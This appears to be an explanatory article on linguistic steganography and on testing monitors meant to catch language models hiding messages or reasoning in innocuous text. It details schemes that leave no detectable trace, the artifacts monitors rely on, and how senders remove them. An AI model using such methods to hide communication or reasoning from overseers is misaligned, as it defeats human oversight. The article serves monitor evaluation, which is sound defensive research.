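# Fluency artifacts in tests of whether monitors detect steganographic text

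## Hidden messages in text and what a monitor can notice

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker does not suspect a message is there. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide that it exists. Linguistic steganography hides the message in the word choices and sentence structure of written text. Closely related methods use spacing and invisible characters.

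AI safety researchers study hidden messages in text because language models now write text that other programs act on. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) study model responses that answer a visible question while carrying a second message to another recipient. *NEST* (2026) is about the chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer. Overseers can check that reasoning for signs of trouble, but the check fails if the model encodes its real reasoning in innocuous sentences. Researchers therefore build monitors and test them on texts with hidden messages, which they usually create themselves using their own encoding schemes. These texts often read badly, so a monitor can score well just by flagging bad writing.

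### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the standard scenario for hidden messages in 1984, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) still starts from it. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but the warden, Eve, inspects every one. If anything looks suspicious, she stops the exchange and punishes them. Alice and Bob therefore need letters that look innocent to Eve but also carry a hidden message.

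In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons traced the problem to systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, where an inspecting party decodes the traffic to make sure that it contains the agreed content and nothing else. In his simplest construction, two different coded forms decode to the same approved message. The inspector decodes whichever one arrives and finds what he expected. The receiver also looks at which form arrived and learns one bit, 0 for one form and 1 for the other. Text steganography applies the same method to ordinary prose, where a choice between two acceptable ways to write something can carry a bit.

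Alice is the sender, Bob is the receiver, and Eve is the monitor, which judges whether a text hides a message. A monitor can be a person, a trained classifier, a language model with instructions, or a simple numerical score. The payload is the hidden message, measured in bits. The encoding scheme is the rule, known to Alice and Bob, for turning the payload into choices in a text and recovering it from them. The resulting text is the stegotext. A cover is an ordinary text with no hidden message.

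In older work, the "cover" is a particular text that the sender edits. When a language model writes the stegotext from scratch, there is no original to edit, so "cover" refers instead to the whole class of texts that the stegotext should resemble, as Norelli and Bronstein (2025) explain in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*. A researcher who tests a monitor on such stegotexts has to find covers for comparison, and the test's results depend heavily on which ones they choose.

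### Four families of hand-built schemes

The oldest family of methods for hiding messages in text needs no computer. In an acrostic, the first letters of the sentences spell the message: "Nobody expects rain tomorrow. Our picnic can go ahead. Olives and bread are in the basket. Ned will bring lemonade." Here the message is NOON. Four letters, each chosen freely from 26, carry about 19 bits.

Synonym schemes use a shared codebook that assigns bits to words with similar meanings. For example, if "big" means 0 and "large" means 1, and "begin" means 0 and "start" means 1, then "The big shop will start its sale on Monday" carries 01. The payload is small because a text contains a limited number of suitable words. Dimgba and Williams tried a synonym scheme on 160 model responses; 52 contained no usable word, and the rest carried between one and four bits each.

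Invisible characters can carry a message without changing the text a human reader sees. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes several that take up no width on the screen. In Dimgba and Williams's version, one of these stands for 0 and another for 1, and the sender inserts a string of eight before the final full stop. A program that lists the characters detects the extra ones immediately.

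The last family of methods uses a language model to hide the message. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the most probable tokens after "We walked to the" are "park", "shop", "beach" and "station". Alice and Bob agree that "park" and "beach" mean 0 and that "shop" and "station" mean 1. To send a 1, Alice continues with "shop". Bob runs the same model on the same opening words, sees the same candidates and reads off the bit. Dimgba and Williams use a secret key to split the eight most probable tokens in this way, which gives a payload rate of one bit per token. That is far more than synonyms allow, but the payload now affects the choice of every word.

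### Perplexity, AUROC and false alarms

The usual measure of how much the wording has suffered is perplexity. A token's surprisal, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over its probability: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, 3 for an eighth. Perplexity is two to the power of the average surprisal per token. Take four tokens in the middle of a recipe, with invented probabilities:

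| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| add | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| chopped | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| onion | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 8 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. A codebook then replaces "chopped" with "hewn", to which the model gives a probability of 1/2048, or 11 bits. If the other three probabilities stay the same, the total rises to 16 bits, the average to 4, and the perplexity to 2⁴ = 16, so one awkward word quadruples the perplexity.

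Perplexity depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, so a perplexity score means little unless the model is named. It also depends on the length of the text. Norelli and Bronstein point out that models usually give lower probabilities to the first few tokens, so short texts look less plausible than long ones of the same quality. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) lists perplexity and fluency among the established measures for telling stegotext from benign text, along with trained classifiers and human judgment.

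A monitor typically gives each text a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose that three stegotexts score 9, 7 and 4, and four covers score 8, 3, 2 and 1. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random stegotext outscores a random cover. The stegotext that scored 9 outscores all four covers, and the other two each outscore three, so the stegotext has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs and the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. With a threshold of 7, the monitor catches two of the three stegotexts and wrongly flags one of the four covers, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 9 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then misses the stegotext that scored 7.

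AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a pooled AUROC also averages over schemes, so a high value can hide poor detection of one scheme or at a strict threshold. Dimgba and Williams took 104 responses from two small open models and made four versions of each: clean, next-token encoded, synonym encoded, and with invisible characters. Their detector reached a pooled AUROC of 0.90, with 0.99 for next-token encoding, 0.73 for synonyms and 1.00 for invisible characters. At a strict threshold that flagged one of the 104 clean responses, the detector caught 51 of the next-token stegotexts, all 104 with invisible characters, and one of the synonym stegotexts.

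### What else differs besides the message

A typical stegotext differs from its comparison text in at least two ways. It carries a message, and its writer had to choose the word at each encoding point to fit the payload rather than for good style. Very often, the two texts also have different writers, human or machine.

In principle, a text can follow the constraint without carrying a message. Alice could use the same codebook but choose by coin toss at every slot. The result would read just as awkwardly as a real stegotext, so a monitor that responds to awkwardness would flag both.

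In much of the field's testing, people wrote the covers and a language model wrote the stegotexts. Most of the 60 detection methods that Yan and colleagues reviewed used the same few datasets: 46 used tweets, 43 used IMDB film reviews and 31 used news articles. Researchers usually take sentences from the dataset as covers, then prompt a language model with the opening words of those sentences to generate the stegotexts. A classifier that could only tell human prose from machine prose would do very well on such a test. Dimgba and Williams warn that being able to separate human from machine text does not show that a detector can separate encoded from unencoded output of one model.

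Encoded and ordinary text can differ in style even when the same model writes both. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which summaries of loan applications carried a hidden code that helped the receiver predict the lending decision. The experiment compared the receiver with a "sentinel", a decoder trained to make the same prediction from 1,500 ordinary summaries. Across six schemes, the receiver beat the sentinel by 27 to 52 percentage points. This is a cleverer test than asking whether a text looks odd, because it measures how useful the hidden content is to someone who can decode it. But under one of the schemes, the encoded summaries were long, analytical and full of hedges, while the sentinel had trained on short bullet lists, so some of its disadvantage there may come from unfamiliar prose.

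Dimgba and Williams improved on the usual protocol by having the same models write both the clean and the encoded texts. It is still fairly clear that their detector mostly picks up unexpected words. Fifteen of its 17 features derive from the probabilities that two other language models assign to the wording. Ten of those fifteen alone gave an AUROC of 0.891, against 0.897 for all 17 (before the separate scan for invisible characters). The detector works on next-token encoding because that scheme produces many unexpected words.

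The confusion runs in the other direction as well. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate how suspicious a text is, and checked these ratings on benign text first. Between 94% and 99% of ordinary dataset answers fell at or below the threshold, as they should. So did 93% to 100% of texts that carried a code in their capitalisation, their whitespace, or the formatting and line breaks of their sentences. The message was there and the monitor's ratings did not move. (The threshold had a modest purpose, which was to certify that an output is clearly more suspicious than benign text, and for that it seems adequate.)

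A high detection score, in short, leaves open which of the differences produced it.

### Four claims that a test might support

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. People draw at least four conclusions from a good detection score:

1. The monitor catches this encoding scheme, as the researchers built it.
2. The monitor catches encoding across schemes, including schemes that played no part in its design.
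3. The monitor reads the message.
4. The monitor would catch fluent messages from a more capable system.

Stilted wording is fair evidence for a claim about one scheme as built, because if everything the scheme produces reads oddly, a filter for oddness catches it. The clearest example is Dimgba and Williams's scanner for invisible characters, which separated 160 encoded texts from their 160 clean versions without a mistake and without needing to understand the text. False alarms remain a concern. If the cover texts in the test were unusually polished, the monitor will flag more innocent text in use than it did in the test, because hurried notes and bad translations are stilted too.

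A cue specific to one encoding scheme becomes a confound when someone claims that the monitor catches encoding in general. For example, a scanner for invisible characters can't detect a message encoded through synonym swaps. Testing on several schemes helps only partly, because schemes built by the same few people may share a defect. If three schemes all produce awkward prose, a monitor could pass all three tests by detecting awkwardness.

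Eve can detect a hidden message without being able to read it. Yan and colleagues define detection as a yes-or-no classification that does not require extracting the payload, and *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* likewise notes that an adversary may detect steganography and still be unable to recover the message. *NEST* scores the two abilities separately, with one language model as a monitor that tries to detect hidden content and another as a translator that tries to decode it. A perplexity score cannot reveal what a message says, because two stegotexts that carry opposite instructions in equally awkward prose get the same score. A monitor's output would count as evidence of reading only if it changed with the payload while the awkwardness stayed constant.

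The monitor was scored on texts that were not fluent. If it relied on stilted wording to detect hidden messages, fluent stegotext from a more capable system would lack that cue, and the score doesn't show how well the monitor would do. The score would still be informative if the monitor relied on a cue that a capable writer cannot remove.

### Incidental and intrinsic artifacts

A fluency artifact is any stilted wording, improbable token or odd formatting that hiding a message leaves in the resulting stegotext. An artifact is incidental if the sender could remove it and still deliver the same payload at the same rate, and intrinsic if the sender's scheme cannot avoid it at that rate.

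Abrupt endings are a good example of an incidental artifact. Yan and colleagues observe that in current experiments the text usually stops as soon as the last bit is encoded, often mid-thought, which makes it obviously unnatural. Norelli and Bronstein had the same problem and fixed it by adding a few filler tokens to the end of the hidden text, which gives the visible text room to finish. The payload still arrives intact, at very nearly the same rate. A monitor that relied on abrupt endings would therefore be detecting an easily fixed flaw in the implementation.

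Norelli and Bronstein's own scheme also shows an intrinsic artifact. It hides one text inside another of equal length. For each token of the hidden text, it records the token's rank among the model's predictions, such as first or fortieth. It then writes the stegotext by choosing, at each step, the token with the recorded rank. After "Gaius Julius" in a sentence about the Gallic wars, Llama 3 8B, the open model they used, gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%, so ordinary sampling would almost always produce it. The stegotext continues with "Caesar" only if the next recorded rank is 1. In a news article they analysed, only about 40% of tokens had rank 1. The scheme therefore passes over near-certain words much more often than ordinary writing does, and polishing the stegotext can't fix this, because changing the ranks would change the hidden text.

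Hiding a message in text can make the text less probable to a language model, but the drop can be modest. Norelli and Bronstein compared stegotexts with 1,000 Reddit posts and comments, all cut to 85 tokens, and the stegotexts' probabilities fell within the range of the real posts. On average the stegotexts were still less probable than the texts hidden inside them, and the same shift appeared with a second model, Phi-3. The size of the drop depends on the payload. When they hid a 32-character string of random-looking letters and digits in a recipe, the recipe came out as gibberish.

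Many artifacts are partly incidental and partly intrinsic to the scheme. In the recipe above, "hewn" is incidental, because the slot would still carry one bit if the codebook used "diced" instead. But the payload, not the context, would still decide between "chopped" and "diced". Wherever cooks prefer one of the two, texts from this scheme will use the other too often, and this overuse is intrinsic to a fixed two-word codebook at one bit per slot.

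A monitor that detects an intrinsic artifact will still detect it in better implementations, including those of a more capable system, as long as the scheme and rate stay the same. These conditions matter because a sender can disturb the text less by hiding fewer bits per token, and some schemes reproduce a model's ordinary output probabilities exactly.

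## Why encoding a message disturbs the text, and when it does not

Ordinary generation draws each token at random according to the language model's probabilities. Hiding a message replaces the random draw with a choice that depends on the message's content. The wording shows no trace of the message if tokens still come up as often as the model's probabilities require. Otherwise, a monitor that sees enough text can notice that some tokens come up too often or too rarely.

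### Two definitions of security

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how much a scheme gives away, which Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, restate. Let P_c(x) be the probability that a cover reads exactly x, and P_s(x) the probability that a stegotext does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is

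D(P_c ‖ P_s) = Σ P_c(x) · log₂ [P_c(x) / P_s(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. A text that is twice as likely to be a cover as a stegotext contributes one bit of evidence, and the divergence is the average of this evidence over covers. Cachin's terms, as Xiang, Ou and colleagues (2025) set them out in *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography*, are "ε-secure" for a scheme with a divergence of at most ε and "perfectly secure" for one with a divergence of zero. Perfect security holds against any monitor, however much computing power it has.

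Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn published a less demanding definition in 2002. It considers only monitors that run in feasible time, but lets the monitor's owner choose the hidden message. A scheme is secure if every such monitor flags stegotexts and covers almost equally often, with a difference that becomes negligible as the secret key gets longer. In a test, the detection rate then equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. This definition lets the sender use pseudo-random numbers, which no feasible monitor can tell from truly random ones.

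Both definitions leave open what counts as a cover. For stegotext written by a language model, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Secure Generative Linguistic Steganography*, distinguish the gap between human writing and the model's ordinary output from the gap between that output and the model's output with a message inside. Designers of encoding schemes mostly work on the second gap and leave the first to progress in language modelling. Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, explain that such a scheme can make detecting the message as hard as detecting that the model wrote the text. This gives little protection in a channel where only people write.

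### A language with four tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose probabilities don't change from step to step. Alice wants to send Bob one bit per token. They agree that A and C mean 0 and that B and D mean 1. To send a bit, Alice picks one of the two tokens that stand for it, at random in proportion to the model's probabilities.

| Token | Model's probability | Surprisal | Probability in Alice's text |
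|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.4 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.333 |
| C | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.1 |
| D | 0.125 | 3 bits | 0.167 |

The model would produce A or C 62.5% of the time. Alice's bits are random, so half of them are 0, and A and C together make up only 50% of the text. A's share falls from 50% to 40% and C's from 12.5% to 10%, while the shares of B and D rise.

Dai and Cai derive a short formula for schemes of this kind. If each token carries k bits, the divergence per token is k minus the entropy of the groups, where entropy is the average surprisal of learning which group the model itself would have picked. Here that is 1 − 0.954, or 0.046 bits per token. (KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the reverse order gives 0.047.)

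Ordinary text in this language has an average surprisal of 1.75 bits per token, a perplexity of 3.36. Alice's text averages 1.867 bits, a perplexity of 3.65. This shift of 0.117 bits is small compared with the standard deviation of a single ordinary token's surprisal, which is 0.83 bits. Over 20 tokens, the total surprisal shifts by about 0.6 standard deviations, and over 200 tokens by about 2.0. A monitor that ranked texts by perplexity would therefore have an AUROC of roughly 0.67 on the 20-token texts and 0.92 on the 200-token texts, even though the scheme is the same for both.

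A scheme can also leave clearer traces than its perplexity suggests. B and D together make up 37.5% of the tokens in ordinary text and 50% in Alice's. If Eve knew the groups, she could count these tokens to tell the two kinds of text apart, with an AUROC of about 0.79 over 20 tokens and 0.99 over 200.

The divergence also limits how well any monitor can perform. It adds up from token to token, so 20 tokens of Alice's text diverge by 0.91 bits in total. By Pinsker's inequality, which Dai and Cai use for this purpose, a monitor's detection rate can then exceed its false-positive rate by at most √(0.35 × 0.91), or about 0.56. For 200 tokens, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit.

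### The same payload without the disturbance

Alice's first codebook disturbs the text because of how it groups the tokens. If A alone instead means 0, and B, C and D all mean 1, each group has a total probability of 0.5. Random bits then reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, and each token still carries one bit.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when a scheme divides the vocabulary into groups and random bits select the group, the divergence is zero if all the groups are equally probable and positive otherwise. Their own scheme, Adaptive Dynamic Grouping, rebuilds the groups at every step to make them as close to equally probable as possible. Real probabilities rarely divide into exactly equal groups, so a small divergence remains, although the paper's title calls the scheme provably secure.

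Alice can increase the payload with a different code, in which A stands for 0, B for 10, C for 110 and D for 111. To send 011010, she writes A (0), C (110) and B (10). If the bits are random, A appears half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, which matches the model's own probabilities. The text therefore has the ordinary perplexity of 3.36. It carries 1.75 bits per token on average, more than Alice's first scheme, which visibly disturbed the text. This seems to contradict the claim that every hidden payload must make a text more complex. The payload must look random for the code to work this way, so Alice encrypts her message first.

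The code fits exactly because each probability in the example is a power of one half. Real models' probabilities usually aren't. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.95, the shortest code that token can have is one bit, so random bits will select it only half the time. Dai and Cai give the example of "It is on top", after which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "of" a very high probability. After "I like your", many words are plausible, so a choice forced by the message bits does little harm.

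Dai and Cai measured this effect by having the smallest GPT-2 model write 40 tokens from each of 50 openings and computing the divergence for all 2,000 next-token distributions. Dividing the vocabulary at random into eight equal-sized groups, which encodes three bits per token, gave an average divergence of 0.7 bits per token. Prefix codes like the one above, rebuilt at every step by Huffman coding, gave 0.12. With both methods, divergence was low at most steps, but a second cluster of steps lay near the maximum of 3 bits for the groups and 1 bit for the codes. Much of the divergence comes from this minority of steps, where the model is nearly certain of the next word. Dai and Cai therefore propose encoding only where the distortion is below a threshold and drawing ordinary tokens elsewhere, which reduces the payload.

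### Covers from a different sampling setting

So far, we have compared Alice's text with ordinary random draws from the same model. Suppose a researcher instead makes the covers by having the model pick the most probable token every time. In the four-token language, such a cover is a string of As, with a perplexity of 2.

A perplexity monitor now detects both of Alice's schemes. It is almost perfect even on the prefix code, which does not change the model's probabilities, because a 20-token text from that code is all A's only about once in a million times. But the monitor would flag text sampled at random from the model, with no message in it, just as often, so it is detecting the sampling setting rather than the message. Real tests are rarely this extreme, but a lower temperature (a setting that makes probable tokens more probable still) or a rule that discards unlikely tokens creates a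 milder version of the same problem.

### Schemes that keep the model's probabilities

Prefix codes lose precision because they convert one token at a time into a whole number of bits. Arithmetic coding, a data compression technique, and its variant range coding avoid this by treating the whole message as one number. For example, an eight-bit message is a number from 0 to 255, such as 200. To send 200, Alice divides the range from 0 to 256 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A gets 0 to 128, B gets 128 to 192, C gets 192 to 224, and D gets the rest. The number 200 is in C's part, so she writes C. She then divides the range from 192 to 224 in the same proportions, finds 200 in A's part, and writes A. She continues until 200 is the only whole number left in the range. Bob has the same model, so he can use the tokens to narrow the range in the same way and recover 200.

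Yan and Murawaki identify two flaws in the plain version. First, because the message is a whole number, each token's share of the possible messages may not exactly match its probability. A token with a probability of 0.65 should get 42,598.4 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit messages, but 42,599 messages select it. Second, the plain version reuses the same randomness for many tokens. They fix both flaws by shifting the message number before each token by a pseudo-random amount that Alice and Bob both derive from their key, wrapping around within the current range. The shifted number is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, whatever the message, so each token is chosen with exactly its own probability. Bob reverses the shifts at the end. Because the shifts are pseudo-random, the method is secure in Hopper's sense rather than Cachin's. On GPT-2 the plain version already diverged by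 only about 10⁻¹⁴ bits per token, so by this measure the shift is far more important for the security proof than for avoiding detection by a real monitor.

In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues introduced iMEC, a method based on minimum-entropy coupling. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities for messages and tokens. Its rows add up to the message's probabilities and its columns to the model's token probabilities, so any coupling leaves the text's distribution intact. iMEC looks for the coupling with the lowest entropy, which lets Bob learn as much as possible about the message from the token. For a one-bit message in the four-token language, this gives the grouping already described, with A for 0 and the other three tokens for 1. According to Yan and Murawaki, iMEC needs a lot of computation and sometimes delivers wrong bits.

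People often mention Meteor, which Kaptchuk and colleagues published in 2021, together with these methods. It adapts arithmetic coding but handles each token separately, which wastes some of the available payload. Yan and Murawaki compared it with other schemes by hiding random 128-bit messages in GPT-2 text, with 1,000 texts per scheme:

| Scheme | Average divergence, bits per token | Payload, bits per token | Share of entropy used |
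|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% |
| Adaptive Dynamic Grouping | 0.00016 | 4.81 | 81.6% |
| Meteor (unsorted) | 0.042 | 4.17 | 72.0% |
| iMEC | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% |
| Range coding with shifts | 0 | 5.93 | 100.0% |

Proofs support the zero divergences. Meteor's divergence is nearly as large as that of Alice's crude first scheme, so on these figures it does not preserve the distribution. Its divergence was lower, at 0.012, with the larger Llama-2-7b. The survey by Yan and colleagues also lists Meteor as altering the distribution, but it shares two authors with the range-coding work, so it does not independently confirm this.

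Alice's crude scheme diverges by a total of 0.91 bits over 20 tokens. Meteor reaches the same total after about 22 tokens, arithmetic coding after about 470, and Adaptive Dynamic Grouping after about 5,700. Whether the divergence of the last two matters therefore depends on how much text a monitor sees from one sender.

Besides a secret key, all of these schemes require Alice to control how the model picks its tokens. She and Bob both need the same model, the same prompt and the full list of next-token probabilities, and range coding also requires them to agree on the message's length. A chat service that returns only finished text provides neither the probabilities nor control over token choice. Even with full access, the probabilities can vary slightly between computers, and a small shift may garble the message.

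Tokenisation causes a subtler problem because Alice sends letters, not tokens. If she wrote "any" and then "thing", Bob's software may read the single token "anything" and decode incorrectly from that point on. Some remedies remove ambiguous tokens from the candidates, but this changes the probabilities that the scheme is meant to preserve. Of the six remedies that Yan and colleagues compare, three guarantee correct decoding but alter the distribution, two keep the distribution but cannot guarantee correct decoding, and one, SyncPool, guarantees correct decoding and keeps the distribution but needs more computation. A proof of zero divergence for a core scheme may therefore not hold for the complete program that produced a set of test texts.

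### The range-coding tests

Yan and Murawaki also tested whether classifiers or people could recognise their stegotexts. For the classifier test, the same model generated the covers and the stegotexts at a temperature of 1, with the full vocabulary available. Each text began with ten words from a web corpus, and each cover had as many tokens as its paired stegotext. This design isolates the message well because it removes differences in model, sampling settings and length.

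Three pretrained language classifiers (BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa), trained separately for each writing model, did no better than guessing:

| Writing model | Classifier accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.9–51.1% | 47.8% |
| OPT-1.3b | 48.1–52.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama-2-7b | 47.7–51.3% | 50.6% |

For the last column, three people judged a shuffled mix of 250 stegotexts and 250 covers. The reported accuracy and recall imply that the judges flagged about 47% of the GPT-2 stegotexts and about 52% of the GPT-2 covers.

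These results agree with the proof, but they support it less than they seem to. The classifiers were tested only on range coding and SparSamp, another scheme with a proven divergence of zero. Each classifier also received only about 40 to 60 training updates, given 5,000 texts or pairs, batches of 2,048 and 20 passes through the data. A classifier that had learned nothing would produce the same accuracies. Testing the same classifiers on a scheme known to disturb the text would have shown whether they could detect anything.

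The human result needs a similar caution, because text from GPT-2 at full randomness reads strangely with or without a message. One of the published stegotexts contains "sensors scanned at the bottom of the computer", and its cover contains "the lights rise over me". The median perplexities are also close, at 82.8 for the stegotexts and 81.1 for ordinary sampling. The judges compared odd text with equally odd text, which is the right way to find the effect of the message but does not suggest that these texts would pass unnoticed among human writing.

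Matching the lengths also leaves one cue in place, the text's total surprisal. Each token narrows the range by a factor equal to its probability, so a 128-bit message is complete when the total surprisal reaches about 128 bits. If the text stops there, as it did in these experiments, every stegotext ends near the same total, while the totals of ordinary texts with the same number of tokens vary more. In the four-token language, a text carrying a 35-bit payload in the prefix code ends at a total of about 35 bits, whereas the totals of ordinary 20-token texts scatter around 35 bits with a standard deviation of 3.7.

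A monitor with access to the model and the opening words could add up the surprisals and look for this regularity. Yan and Murawaki leave the stopping point out of their proof, reasoning that a monitor cannot efficiently compute the probability of stopping. That seems too hasty, because the token probabilities alone determine the width of the range. Their classifiers never saw those probabilities, so the classifiers' failure is little evidence about whether a monitor could detect this regularity. The artifact is incidental, like the abrupt endings that the same stopping rule produces.

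### Text that is too probable

Hiding a message can also make text more probable than ordinary text. Many schemes discard unlikely tokens before encoding to keep the text readable. If Alice uses only two of her four tokens, A for 0 and B for 1, the average surprisal falls to 1.5 bits and the perplexity to 2.83, below the 3.36 of ordinary text.

The result would read smoothly but be easy to detect by counting C's and D's, because it would contain neither, and only 0.3% of ordinary 20-token texts lack both. Cachin's divergence is infinite here because covers contain tokens that the scheme can never produce. However, a monitor that treats high perplexity as suspicious would usually rank these stegotexts as less suspicious than the covers. Its AUROC would be about 0.12 over 20 tokens, far worse than guessing.

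Yang and colleagues (2021) named this tension the Psic effect, short for "perceptual-statistical imperceptibility conflict". Text that looks better to a reader can match the covers less well statistically, and the reverse. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, observed it in several older schemes. One of these, RNN-Stega, uses a neural network trained on film reviews and encodes bits in the choice among its most probable next words. As the payload rose from 1.98 to 3.35 bits per word, the perplexity rose from 10.2 to 17.0. The divergence from real reviews fell at the same time, from 0.303 to 0.227. (The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that stays finite.)

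The likely reason is that a small payload confines the scheme to a few very predictable words. A larger payload forces it to use rarer words, which real reviewers also use. *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding* (Shen, Ji and Han, 2020) describes the same trade-off in a scheme where a parameter K controls how many candidate tokens remain available. Raising K brings the text closer to the model's distribution and makes rarely used tokens more likely to appear.

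It is less clear how strong the effect is for human readers, because Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rather than people to judge the quality of the texts. They also warn that perplexity and divergence are poor measures for comparing different methods, but this problem doesn't affect the RNN-Stega figures, which compare that method only with itself.

Their detection results again depend heavily on the cover text. At about 2.5 bits per word, three classifiers separated arithmetic-coded GPT-2 text from real film reviews with 85% to 92% accuracy. Yet Yan and Murawaki found that arithmetic coding departs from GPT-2's own distribution by only 0.002 bits per token. Both findings can be correct, because the classifiers could also detect any difference between GPT-2's writing and that of human reviewers. The payloads differed too, and the lower payload may have restricted the scheme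 to more predictable words.

### A stegotext identical to its cover

If stegotexts and covers have exactly the same distribution over whole texts, then every property of a text, including its meaning, is distributed identically in both. Xiang and colleagues are therefore mistaken, for a divergence over whole texts, when they argue that even zero divergence is not enough because a statistical match might overlook meaning, style and structure. Their objection applies if the stegotexts match only a language model's distribution and the model's text differs from what people in the channel write.

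CLstega avoids disturbing the cover text by changing the model instead. It uses BERT, a model that can predict a missing word from the words around it. Alice takes an ordinary sentence and masks one word, for example "discover". If BERT's top prediction for the gap is "discover", the position means 0; otherwise it means 1. When a position has the wrong value for her message, Alice trains the model further until its top prediction gives the right value. Bob receives the unaltered sentence, runs the retrained model on it and reads off the bits.

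On 10,000 English sentences, the method carried 0.42 bits per word when it used only nouns, verbs and other content words, and 0.95 when it used nearly all words. Bob recovered every bit once the retraining had run long enough. Three detectors scored between 49.6% and 50.4%. They could not have done better than chance, because each stegotext was word for word an ordinary sentence.

The message is in the retrained model, which Alice must get to Bob and must change whenever she wants to send something new with the same sentences. Xiang and colleagues do not discuss how she would deliver the model. Because the sentences do not depend on the message, no monitor that reads only the sentences can beat chance. To detect the message, a monitor would have to examine the model file.

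## Finding out which cues a monitor uses

A high detection score does not show which difference between covers and stegotexts the monitor used. The easiest way to narrow this down is to measure the visible differences and test how well they separate the two kinds of text without the monitor.

### Measuring the surface of both classes

The measurements belong in a table with covers in one column and stegotexts in the other. Each property can reveal a different artifact:

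| Property | Example of what it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Length, and how the text ends | Stegotexts that stop mid-sentence when the payload runs out |
| Punctuation, capitals and line breaks | A code in the formatting |
| Non-printing characters | Invisible characters that carry bits |
| Vocabulary | Overused codebook words, or rare words that never appear |
| Mean perplexity under a named model | Text that is awkward throughout, or too predictable |
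| Largest surprisals in each text | One forced word in an otherwise fluent text |

The table should list perplexity and the largest surprisals in separate rows because an average can conceal one very unlikely word. Suppose a cover has ten tokens with a surprisal of 3 bits each. In a stegotext of the same length, nine tokens have 2 bits each and one forced word has 12. Both texts total 30 bits and so have a perplexity of 8, but the largest surprisal is 3 bits in the cover and 12 in the stegotext. For the same reason, the table should give the spread of each property as well as its average.

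Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, published a small table of this kind. Their covers were human-written film reviews, news sentences and tweets. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on each source and had it write stegotexts with three encoding schemes. These are the averages for film reviews:

| Text | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written covers | 25.6 | 254 |
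| Arithmetic coding | 26.5 | 262 |
| Adaptive Dynamic Grouping | 27.8 | 256 |
| Huffman coding | 24.0 | 119 |

The Huffman-coded texts have less than half the perplexity of the covers, so a monitor could do well on them by flagging text that is too smooth. For the other two schemes, the averages are so close that mean perplexity alone could hardly explain a high score. In the news data there is also a small difference in length, with 26.1 tokens for arithmetic coding against 23.1 for the covers. (The absolute perplexities need some caution, because the paper's text gives the film reviews an average of about 1,060.)

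### A classifier that sees only the surface

The next step is to train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree, on only the measurements in the table. It should use the same training and test texts as the monitor. A stegotext and the cover that shares its prompt should both be in the training set or both be in the test set, because otherwise the classifier can learn the topics.

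If the monitor has an AUROC of 0.93 and the surface classifier reaches 0.92, the test gives no reason to think that the monitor detects anything beyond surface features. If the surface classifier reaches only 0.60, the monitor must be using something that isn't in the table. This could be a subtle effect of the encoding or another artifact.

A monitor and a surface classifier can both score 0.92 while using different features, so it helps to compare their mistakes. If both miss the same stegotexts and flag the same covers, they probably rely on similar cues. Some published monitors, such as Dimgba and Williams's 17-feature detector, are already close to being surface classifiers.

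Researchers in natural-language inference learned the value of such baselines in 2018. In that task, a system reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "Nobody is playing music", and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have got about a third of the answers right. On the standard datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, it got about 67% and 53% right.

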